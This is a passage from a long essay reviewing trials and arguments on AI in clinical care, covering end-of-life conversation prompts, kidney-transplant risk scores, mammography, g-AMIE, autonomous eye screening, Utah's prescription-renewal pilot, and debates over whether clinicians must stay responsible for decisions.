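Neither prompt made a measurable difference alone, but together they produced about three more conversations per 100 patients, although the evidence for that increase is borderline. Takvorian and colleagues estimated that the combined effect was 1.55 times what the separate effects would predict, with an interval from 1.00 to 2.40. Referrals to palliative care did not increase, and patients who died had not received significantly less aggressive treatment. Across the four groups, 88% of patients had no conversation on record.

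The result also helps explain the original trial. Pennsylvania's clinicians had received emails comparing them with their peers for about a year before that trial began, and conversations had stayed rare. Adding comparisons alone made no measurable difference in the later trial either, so the lists of named patients and the reminder texts probably contributed more to the original trial's effect.

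Patients do not seem to have been the main obstacle. About half of those sent the survey answered it, and 88% of them wanted to know "all the details" about their illness. Only eight of the 2,267 patients reported concerns about it. The people who answered may have been unusually willing to talk, and someone who wants details in general may not want to hear their odds of dying within months. Many also wanted aggressive care, with 62% willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. A serious illness conversation with these patients might lead to more treatment, and it would still have succeeded if that was what they wanted.

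### Making the next step automatic

Another approach gives the next step to someone other than the oncologist. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, at 15 clinics in Tennessee with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. Their algorithm added up points for risk factors listed in national guidelines and did not use machine learning. A research staff member checked each flagged record for mistakes.

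At seven randomly chosen clinics, the oncologist then got a message explaining why the patient should see a palliative care specialist. An oncologist who disagreed could stop the referral but had to give a reason. If 48 hours passed without an objection, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment. At the other eight clinics, doctors referred patients as usual.

Oncologists stopped the referral for only 31 of 296 patients. Of the remaining 265, 166 accepted the offer. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the others. The difference is far bigger than in either Pennsylvania trial, though the outcome in those trials was a recorded conversation with an oncologist rather than a palliative care visit.

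The oncologist is no longer strictly in the loop here, because the referral goes ahead unless they object. But people still handle the steps that matter to the patient, who gets a call from a nurse and a conversation with a specialist and can refuse both. The design works because the conversation no longer depends on the oncologist taking action, as it did in Pennsylvania.

Among patients who died, 6.5% at the clinics with automatic referrals received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the others. Only 20 patients in the two groups received them, so the estimate is rough, but it is in the same direction as the Pennsylvania result. Patients did not report a better quality of life or feel more "heard and understood". But only 78 patients answered a survey both at the start and after 24 weeks, too few to tell whether the referrals made people feel better or worse.

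### A score that doctors rarely opened

In a German trial called PRIMA-AI, a hospital provided an AI's risk score for the loss of a transplanted kidney, without a prompt. Losing the kidney means going back on dialysis, having another transplant or accepting palliative care. In the trial plan, *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care*, Osmanodja, Sassi and colleagues (2024) hoped the score would raise the proportion of patients who discussed these options from 10–15% to 40–45%.

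*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial of 76 patients with failing kidney transplants at the Charité hospital in Berlin. For 36 of them, chosen at random, doctors could open a tab in the patient's record and see the estimated risk of losing the kidney within a year, along with the main reasons for it. Over 12 months, 14 of these patients (39%) remembered discussing what would happen if the kidney failed, compared with 16 of the 40 patients (40%) whose doctors had no score.

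The model predicted well, giving a random patient who lost the kidney a higher risk than a random patient who did not about 92% of the time. But most doctors rarely used it. One reported using it at every visit, and the others at 0% to 30% of visits. They cited a lack of time, the extra tab, the absence of alerts and a sense that the score made no immediate difference to treatment. The researchers had decided against alerts during development because several physicians did not think the score was relevant to their daily work.

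The trial was also much smaller than planned, and patients in the comparison group had far more conversations than expected. The odds ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.34 to 2.64, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. But it shows that putting an accurate prediction one click away from a busy doctor can leave patients' experience unchanged.

Unlike the Pennsylvania trials, PRIMA-AI measured patients' distress, and the AI's score made no difference to it. This is little reassurance, because doctors seldom opened the score, so it had little chance to upset anyone. Patients already had a median distress score of 6 out of 10 before the AI was switched on, according to *Decisional preferences and distress among kidney transplant recipients with impaired graft function* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026). Cancer clinics commonly take 4 or 5 as a sign of significant distress.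 Of the 71 patients who answered a question about decisions, 65 wanted to make the choice about further treatment themselves or share it with their doctor, which they can do only if someone raises the subject before the kidney fails.

### What doctors and patients worry about

Interviews help explain why clinicians hesitate. *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 doctors, nurses and social workers who treat cancer patients in New York. The interviews were about a planned tool to predict death within six months. Many interviewees welcomed it as a check on wishful thinking. One social worker had seen oncologists struggle to stop treating patients they had grown to love, and thought the tool might temper their optimism.

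A nurse practitioner thought the alerts could also be useful outside the cancer clinic. A surgeon had wanted to amputate part of a patient's body because of an infection, although the patient had little time left. An alert might have prompted the surgeon to call the oncologist first. Another social worker described Chinese immigrant patients who wanted a definite number so that they could prepare their funerals and see relatives.

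The same clinicians feared that a prediction would take away hope. One oncologist said that dying patients often come to a kind of peace as they weaken, and added, "I don't want to disturb the peace." Others wanted evidence of the tool's accuracy before using it to change any decision, and asked how it would keep up with new treatments.

Family doctors in training had similar doubts. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (Postill, Dent and colleagues, 2025), 18 Canadian residents discussed an imaginary AI that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. Several thought a firm date would help the doctor, patient and family plan together. Others said they would take any prediction "with a grain of salt", and one compared living with a known date to hearing a "ticking clock". Another said it "has to be the patient's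 choice" whether to know.

The residents' hopes depended on more precision than the Pennsylvania algorithm has. Many of them also assumed that all AI was "like ChatGPT", although an algorithm that estimates risk from medical records works quite differently and doesn't write text. A doctor who doesn't know this will find it hard to explain to a patient where a prediction came from or how far to trust it.

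Patients and doctors may worry about different things. For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about a model that predicts survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer that usually kills within about a year and a half. Five of 13 patients and 7 of 14 caregivers mentioned loss of hope, but only 1 of 15 neurosurgeons did. Ten of the neurosurgeons worried about whether the model was accurate enough or fitted their patients. The samples were small, and people who did not mention a worry may still have had it.

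Many of the patients and caregivers wanted a doctor to interpret the prediction. One caregiver would accept AI only if a doctor was there to translate it. Another thought a reliable prediction might have led the family to refuse surgery, because the operation had done little for the patient. That family needed the prediction before deciding, so a doctor who kept it private would not have helped them.

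One patient saw an advantage in hearing the prognosis from a machine. She had begged her doctors to save her life for her children's sake, and then worried that they would hold back the truth because she was so upset. She said a prediction "takes the emotions out of it". Sending the prediction only to the doctor would not address her fear, because the doctor would still decide how much to tell her.

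## Where has the clinician's part been reduced, and with what results?

In Pennsylvania, a conversation happened only if an oncologist started one, and at most appointments none did. Other health services have moved some of the clinician's work to software. The table lists four such arrangements, starting with the one that leaves the most to the clinician. The last is designed to leave the least, but seven months after it began, physicians were still approving every case.

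| Arrangement | What the software does | What a clinician still does | How the patient hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Scores each mammogram for risk | Reads every mammogram and decides whom to call back | From the screening service, as before |
| Google's g-AMIE | Interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message | Edits and approves the message, or asks for a consultation | In writing, after approval |
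| Autonomous eye screening | Decides whether the patient needs an eye specialist | Examines the patients it refers | At the clinic, during the same visit |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Interviews the patient and recommends renewal or hands the case over | Approves each renewal at first, and later checks a sample | Through the software, or from a physician if it hands the case over |

### One radiologist in place of two

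Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. Those with the highest score still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one, who could see the score.

A radiologist therefore still decided whether to call a woman back, and used the software as a check. The trial did not change who explained the result, supported the patient or was responsible for mistakes.

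Researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
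| Women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one, because these are the cancers that screening failed to detect. The rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show only that AI was not much worse than a second radiologist. The limit was a rate 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is just below that.

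The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and about 262 without it, in groups of nearly equal size. Yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them sooner will help some women, but others may be treated for a tumor that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show how many women fall into each group.

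AI may have helped with the more dangerous tumors. The AI group had 16% fewer invasive cancers and 27% fewer aggressive cancers diagnosed between screenings, according to the lead researcher, Kristina Lång, in *Fewer hidden tumors?*. These percentages compare small numbers of cancers, so they are less certain than the main result.

Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Dropping the second reader for everybody would have saved 50%, so about one mammogram in eight must still have had two readers. The trial is the best evidence that a health service can safely do with less human checking, because it was large, randomized and done with real patients. But every woman's mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist, so the trial can't show what would happen with none.

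### A physician who edits the message

In Boston, a physician had to watch every patient's chat with Google's AMIE live, which saves no time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called g-AMIE that lets the physician get involved later. G-AMIE interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or any personal medical advice. A second program screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that breaks this rule.

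After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the case, including a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician makes the final decision and is accountable for it, but g-AMIE writes most of the explanation, and nobody is assigned to support the patient.

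The researchers tested this on 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the write-ups without knowing who or what had done the interview.

The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An AI graded the diagnoses, but physicians who rated them also preferred g-AMIE's. The human scores are probably too low, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors normally discuss a diagnosis as they go.

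Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text chat. The consultation times came from an earlier study. Typing to a patient may well be slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. The physicians also found the reviews tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes.

The review did little for accuracy. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved them in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Editing did improve the follow-up plans, and reviewers often added advice on when to seek urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis would not measure. Reviewers were also good at catching invented or missing facts. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so played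 down gallbladder inflammation, an error that a reader could find only by checking the transcript.

One exchange suggests how g-AMIE might handle grave news. An actor asked whether the problem could be something serious, like cancer, and g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities. A real patient would then have gone home to wait for a written message. Physicians in the trial chose between the message and a consultation based on whether they had enough information to send the message, and they could have enough even when the diagnosis was grave. Several also complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient directly. Without a rule that sends bad news to a consultation, a patient could be alone when reading a cancer diagnosis that a physician has approved.

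Nobody has yet reported how g-AMIE performs with real patients. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a larger trial of Google's conversational AI with Included Health, an American health care provider. The trial will compare the AI with standard practice in online appointments.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

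People with diabetes need regular eye examinations because retinopathy can damage their sight before they notice anything wrong. Many never make the separate trip to an eye doctor. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic can photograph the eyes and get a result within minutes.

With IDx-DR, the clinician neither decides nor checks the result, but clinic staff can tell the patient what it means and arrange any referral. The company that makes IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the software's errors, so part of the fifth job, answering for the result, has also moved from the clinician to the company.

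In the trial of 900 adults that supported its FDA authorization, IDx-DR detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. About one in eight people who needed an eye specialist would therefore have been told they could wait a year. An eye doctor might do better, but only for patients who attend an appointment.

The ACCESS trial, which Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether more young people with diabetes would complete an eye examination if they didn't need a separate appointment. It randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an AI examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor, with advice on why the examination mattered. The FDA had authorized the AI system, IDx-DR, only for adults aged 22 and over, so this was a new use.

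Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the referral group. The AI flagged a possible problem in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare that 64% with the referral group's 22%, which is somewhat unfair because someone who has just heard that their eyes may be damaged has a stronger reason to go than someone due for a routine check.

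A rough calculation suggests why a less accurate examination can still protect more people. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy that needs treatment. If 22 of them see an eye doctor who never misses it, 22 get help. If all 100 have the AI examination, it detects 87 cases, and 64% of those patients follow the advice, about 56 reach a specialist. The accuracy figure comes from adults and real attendance would vary, but the AI examination would still get more patients to a specialist even if these estimates were off by a good deal.

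The benefit may come more from where the examination happens than from the software. If a clinic photographed patients' eyes at the same visit and sent the pictures to a human expert, nearly everyone would still complete the examination. Autonomous AI gives a result before the patient leaves, which probably makes follow-up easier, but ACCESS did not test that separately.

Results in routine care are smaller. Johns Hopkins, the hospital system in Baltimore, introduced autonomous AI screening at some of its primary care clinics and not at others. A 2024 study of more than 17,000 adults found that between 2019 and 2021 the rate of yearly eye testing rose 7.6 percentage points more at clinics with the AI. The clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted both groups, but the study is a better guide than ACCESS to what a health system should expect, because a clinic that has the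 camera may not use it on every patient.

AI screening can also help specialists complete more patient visits. On randomly chosen days at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, patients had the AI examination first, and those it cleared did not need to see a specialist. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on those days and 1.14 on the others. The trial did not measure whether patients saw better afterwards.

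### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. State and federal laws do not normally allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signaled it had no plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient can ask the software for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, if the drug is on a list of about 190. The software asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

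The plan has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the software can send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review them afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a random sample. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal includes the name of a licensed physician, and the company must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. In the third phase, a physician would therefore still be accountable for a renewal they might never have seen.

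In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That argument addressed the board's concern about the first phase only.

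Results from the first five months came out in May. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

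Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure, 97%. This is the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one considered appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they knew what the software had recommended.

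Another of Utah's agreements sets a threshold higher than 97%. Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, needs physicians to agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This makes it plausible that many of the disputed renewals were close calls. However, the agreement rate does not show which answer was better for the patient, and it is the wrong measure if a tired reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen.

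About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements it had examined carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of benefit to the later phases. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The published results therefore describe software working under full human review and can't show how patients fare without that review.

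The state has since tightened the conditions for entering the second phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total, and now needs 250 within each group of drugs. Two drugs have also come off the list, including flecainide, which controls heart rhythm but can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The new rule should make it easier to spot problems confined to one type of drug, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. If the software made such a mistake once in every 200 renewals, a run of 250 would still have about a 29% chance of containing none.

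The pilot's first term ran until October 2026. According to the state's FAQ in late October, renewal was not automatic and an extension had yet to be decided. Utah has also gone beyond refills by authorizing Nolla Health to use AI to diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams for it. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription, which is more checking than most people with acne would get from a human doctor. Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

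### From a call-back to a terminal diagnosis

Breast and eye screening have the best results of the four. In both, the software helps with one narrow question, whether a person needs a closer look, and early treatment often works. The screening result is also provisional. The figures for the Swedish trial's AI group imply that radiologists called back roughly 790 women who did not have cancer and 338 who did. A woman who was called back was no doubt frightened, but she had about a 70% chance of not having cancer, and a clinician would examine her before anyone gave her a diagnosis.

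A definite next step for the patient matters as much as an accurate result. Six months later, nine of the 25 young people the AI flagged in ACCESS had not seen an eye specialist, though they knew something might be wrong. A clinic that uses the software could book the appointment before the patient leaves, much as the Tennessee cancer clinics had a nurse phone patients instead of waiting for an oncologist to act.

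Telling someone that they are dying has few of these advantages. The patient's questions are open-ended, such as how long they have, how much pain to expect, whether to continue treatment and what to tell their children. There may be no further test to wait for and no cure to offer, and the next step is often another conversation. If the conversation went badly, the main measures in these studies (cancers found, examinations completed, physicians agreeing) would not show the harm. The actors who played G-AMIE's patients rated it highly for empathy, but they were not ill.

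Utah's officials apply a rule that would keep such a case out of their pilots for now. The more serious and lasting the harm a wrong answer could do, the less willing they are to test the software. They have so far excluded emergencies and patients in unstable condition, and they require the software to hand over to a person when a patient seems to be getting worse.

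## Should a person remain responsible for life-changing decisions?

Utah's officials keep the most serious cases away from software because a wrong answer could do lasting harm. That reason weakens as software makes fewer mistakes, and if software made fewer serious mistakes than doctors, the same concern would be a reason to prefer software. Whether a person should remain responsible even then depends partly on what patients are owed, which clinical trials can't determine.

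Two publications in August 2026 took opposite sides. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argued that in tasks that consist of thinking, AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. The American Medical Association then published a framework that keeps physicians at the center of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people might want this if the model were less likely than a doctor to miss a heart attack.

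Both sides have interests at stake. The association represents doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reported that Vinod Khosla, one of Emanuel's co-authors, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which another co-author runs.

Being responsible for a decision can mean making it, answering for it afterwards, or looking after the person it affects. People often treat an argument for one of these as an argument for the others.

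### A less accurate decision costs lives

The main argument against keeping a doctor in charge is about accuracy.

1. Patients should get the arrangement that makes the fewest harmful mistakes.
2. Once AI is consistently more accurate than doctors at a task, AI alone makes fewer mistakes than AI with a doctor who can overrule it.
3. AI has reached that point in some medical tasks, or soon will.
4. Therefore, doctors should stop overruling AI in those tasks.

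The claim about overruling has good support. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. This fits the joint-error formula, since a very accurate AI leaves a doctor few mistakes to correct. The essay attributes the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate, which is strongest among experts. Similarly, by 2017, chess computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers.

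But chess players agree on what counts as winning. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji replied to the essay that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily mean better care. He pointed to the Kenyan trial, where AI Consult improved written records without a clear effect on treatment failure. Emanuel and colleagues accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, but they also cite a 2023 randomized trial with real patients. In that trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, doctors and patients already share a target for insulin dosing, and they have no such target when deciding how a patient should spend the last months of life.

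Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, wrote in Daily Briefing's *AI and physicians* (2026) that she had more than once acted on a feeling that something was wrong when the scans and scores showed no change. She believes those patients would have fared differently if she had followed the data. Such memories are weak evidence, because people remember the hunches that turned out right. Still, she may have noticed something at the bedside that was not in the record. That would justify overruling the AI in that case, but not a general veto.

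If the argument's claims about accuracy are correct, requiring doctors to have the final say on every diagnosis will lead to some deaths that would otherwise have been avoided. Nobody could identify the people who died for this reason, because each death would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Defenders of the rule need to explain what patients gain in return.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

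Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard offer one answer in a commentary published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but their argument concerns what happens next. UVA Research News quotes it at length in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

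1. Good care often departs from the technically correct answer, because patients' other illnesses, circumstances and goals differ from those of the people in trials.
2. Someone must answer for that departure.
3. A person truly owns a decision only if they reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out.
4. AI has no such stake.
5. Therefore, a clinician must own the decision.

Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who will have to answer for the result, "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty", weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly.

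Having a stake can also make decisions worse. A doctor who fears blame may order a scan mainly for self-protection. In Madanay's experiment, participants lost some confidence in the radiologist when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI did.

A company that accepts liability for its software, as the maker of IDx-DR has, also has a stake in the outcome. It can pay compensation and correct the fault, but it needs someone who knows the patient's case to explain to her family why she got one treatment rather than another.

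Patients seem to agree that a machine cannot be held responsible for a decision. In the interviews reported in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, participants thought AI was highly objective with data but incapable of bearing moral responsibility. Some would forgive a human's error more readily than an AI's. This suggests that families would want to face a person after a mistake, though it does not justify letting doctors make more errors.

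Parsons and Rodman's standard is also strict enough that much human oversight would fail it. In the last phase planned for Utah's prescription pilot, the physician named on a renewal might not have reasoned about it at all, in which case no clinician would own the decision by this standard.

### When the overseer only takes the blame

Such a physician can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) and refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Crootof and colleagues' "liability sponge" is much the same idea.

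The argument is that people should be blamed only for what they could control, and that a person overseeing a complex system often controls very little of it, so holding that person responsible misplaces the blame.

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) describes how software could hide uncertainty from pathologists diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The diagnosis depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experts disagree about borderline cells. Suppose the software gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being another type. Many systems would report only "plasma cell". A pathologist can't tell from that label how close the two probabilities were, yet a patient might start chemotherapy because of it. Gitau adds that pathologists who leave routine slides to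 software may lose the skill they need to catch its errors.

One reply is to give the pathologist real control. Gitau recommends showing the software's confidence and making it easy to disagree. Crootof and colleagues' conditions for fair responsibility (power, information, judgment and time) also support this approach. But a pathologist with real control can also overrule correct answers. If the software is much more accurate than the pathologist, the hospital must either accept those extra errors or limit the pathologist's control and take the blame for the software's mistakes.

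In a 2022 study of 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. The policies can then make flawed systems seem acceptable, because an agency can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. A hospital could similarly defend a sepsis alert like Epic's, which missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test, by saying that doctors always make the final decision.

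A weak check may be better than none, as it was for Michigan's fraud accusations. But that example also supports Green's argument, since a state that relied on such a review would be wrong nearly half the time while appearing careful. Green would require institutions to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. A hospital could do this by publishing how often its clinicians correct the software's errors and how often they override its correct answers.

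### Treatment depends on what the patient wants

A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the patient thinks of it, but two people with the same disease may need different treatments because they want different things. Even a correct diagnosis therefore doesn't settle which treatment to choose. Defenders of the doctor's role conclude that a doctor must make that choice. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), Parsons describes diagnosis as putting a patient's illness into a category and management as setting priorities.

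This difference helps explain why the two sides interpret the evidence differently. Emanuel and colleagues list "prescribing guideline-concordant treatment" among the tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms doctors. Parsons and Rodman think departing from guidelines is often good medicine. A test that scores agreement with guidelines would count those departures as mistakes.

However, if the right treatment depends on the patient's values, the patient should choose it rather than the doctor. The doctor's job is then to find out what matters to the patient and give advice. Doctors often fail to ask, as the Spanish cancer patients in Ruiz Sancho's survey reported. Software could ask every patient, at any hour and for as long as the patient liked.

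But a person who has just learned that they are dying may not yet know what they want. Many people work that out by talking to someone who questions their first answer. *In praise of empathic AI* mostly defends empathic AI, but it warns that AI is so accommodating that people could become self-centered without more judgmental humans to keep them in check. Joe Riley's experience points to a more immediate danger, since AI tools helped him build a case for delaying a treatment he already feared. A doctor who is willing to disagree can be valuable even when the patient has the final say.

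### Reasons a patient can use

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends this right, starting from people's need to deal with powerful institutions they can't easily avoid.

1. In such institutions, people have a strong interest in being able to represent their own values, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes.
2. They can't do these things well without knowing the rules and the reasons behind them.
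3. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. Therefore, people have a right to an explanation.

One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. A medical equivalent would be software that decides who gets onto a transplant list. If it excluded people who had recently drunk alcohol, an excluded patient would need to know the reason in order to stop drinking or point out an error in their record.

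Vredenburgh asks institutions to disclose only a simplified account of the rules, not every step of a calculation. Computer scientists can produce such an account by building a simpler model that imitates the complex one. Either the decision-maker or an expert available free of charge could provide the explanation. Her argument therefore supports having someone who can explain the decision, but that person need not have made it.

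*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) replies that the most plausible versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to provide or not the best way to get what people want from it. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. The philosopher Alex John London similarly argues that in medicine, proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and it was reasonable for patients to take it because it was effective.

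Gerdes (2025) warns that this could lead to "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows an AI without understanding its recommendation and the patient follows the doctor. The danger is real, but it depends on what the patient needs to understand. London's point applies to how the software reached its answer. A woman deciding whether to have chemotherapy mainly needs to know what her disease is, what treatment could achieve and what the treatment would be like. Someone can tell her this without knowing how the software works.

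Explaining the software's reasoning may also protect patients less than they expect. Focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to evaluate an AI's reasons themselves and correct its mistakes. But in the skin study, written reasons made lay people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### A second opinion, or no AI at all

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that AI will inevitably harm some patients through error or bias, and that people have a right to protect themselves effectively. They propose a right to a second opinion, which they argue protects patients better than refusing AI. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits.

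The second opinion could come from an independent AI instead of a doctor. Asking the same AI again is of little use, because a fixed model gives the same answer to the same data. Ploug and Holm also want patients to be told what data the AI uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs and which parts of the work people do. They defend a right to be offered an AI-only decision, even one no doctor can explain, if it is likely to produce a better outcome.

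Suppose a second AI checks the first, each misdiagnoses 5% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 patients, the first AI misdiagnoses about 50, and the second correctly diagnoses about 48 of these. But the second also misdiagnoses about 48 of the 950 patients whom the first got right. When the two agree, they are almost certainly correct. When they disagree and one of them is right, either is equally likely to be the correct one, so the patient needs another test or someone who can judge between them. AIs trained on similar data would also share some mistakes, and a second opinion would miss those. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still need to work out what makes two AIs independent enough.

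Ploug and Holm have also defended a right to refuse AI diagnosis altogether. In the 2023 paper, they treated it mainly as a political right, which lets people act on their concerns about AI's role in society. Holm (2024) still listed "human only" care among the rights patients may need. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that a general right to a human decision is justified, because human judgments can also be biased and hard to explain. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better.

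If AI becomes more accurate than clinicians, someone who insists on a human diagnosis takes on a greater risk. Competent adults are already allowed to take such risks, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. A better reason for limits is that a separate human service would take clinicians' time away from other patients. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends respecting a refusal where this is safe and feasible, without obliging hospitals to run a full parallel system. That seems a fair compromise because it lets people choose a human decision for themselves without imposing one on everyone else.

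### Someone who can stay

In 2022, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued that AI can't replace human empathy in health care. Their argument can be put in three steps.

1. In some kinds of care, patients need someone who is moved by what they are going through and wants to help them for their own sake.
2. AI has no feelings and no concern for anyone, however well it imitates them.
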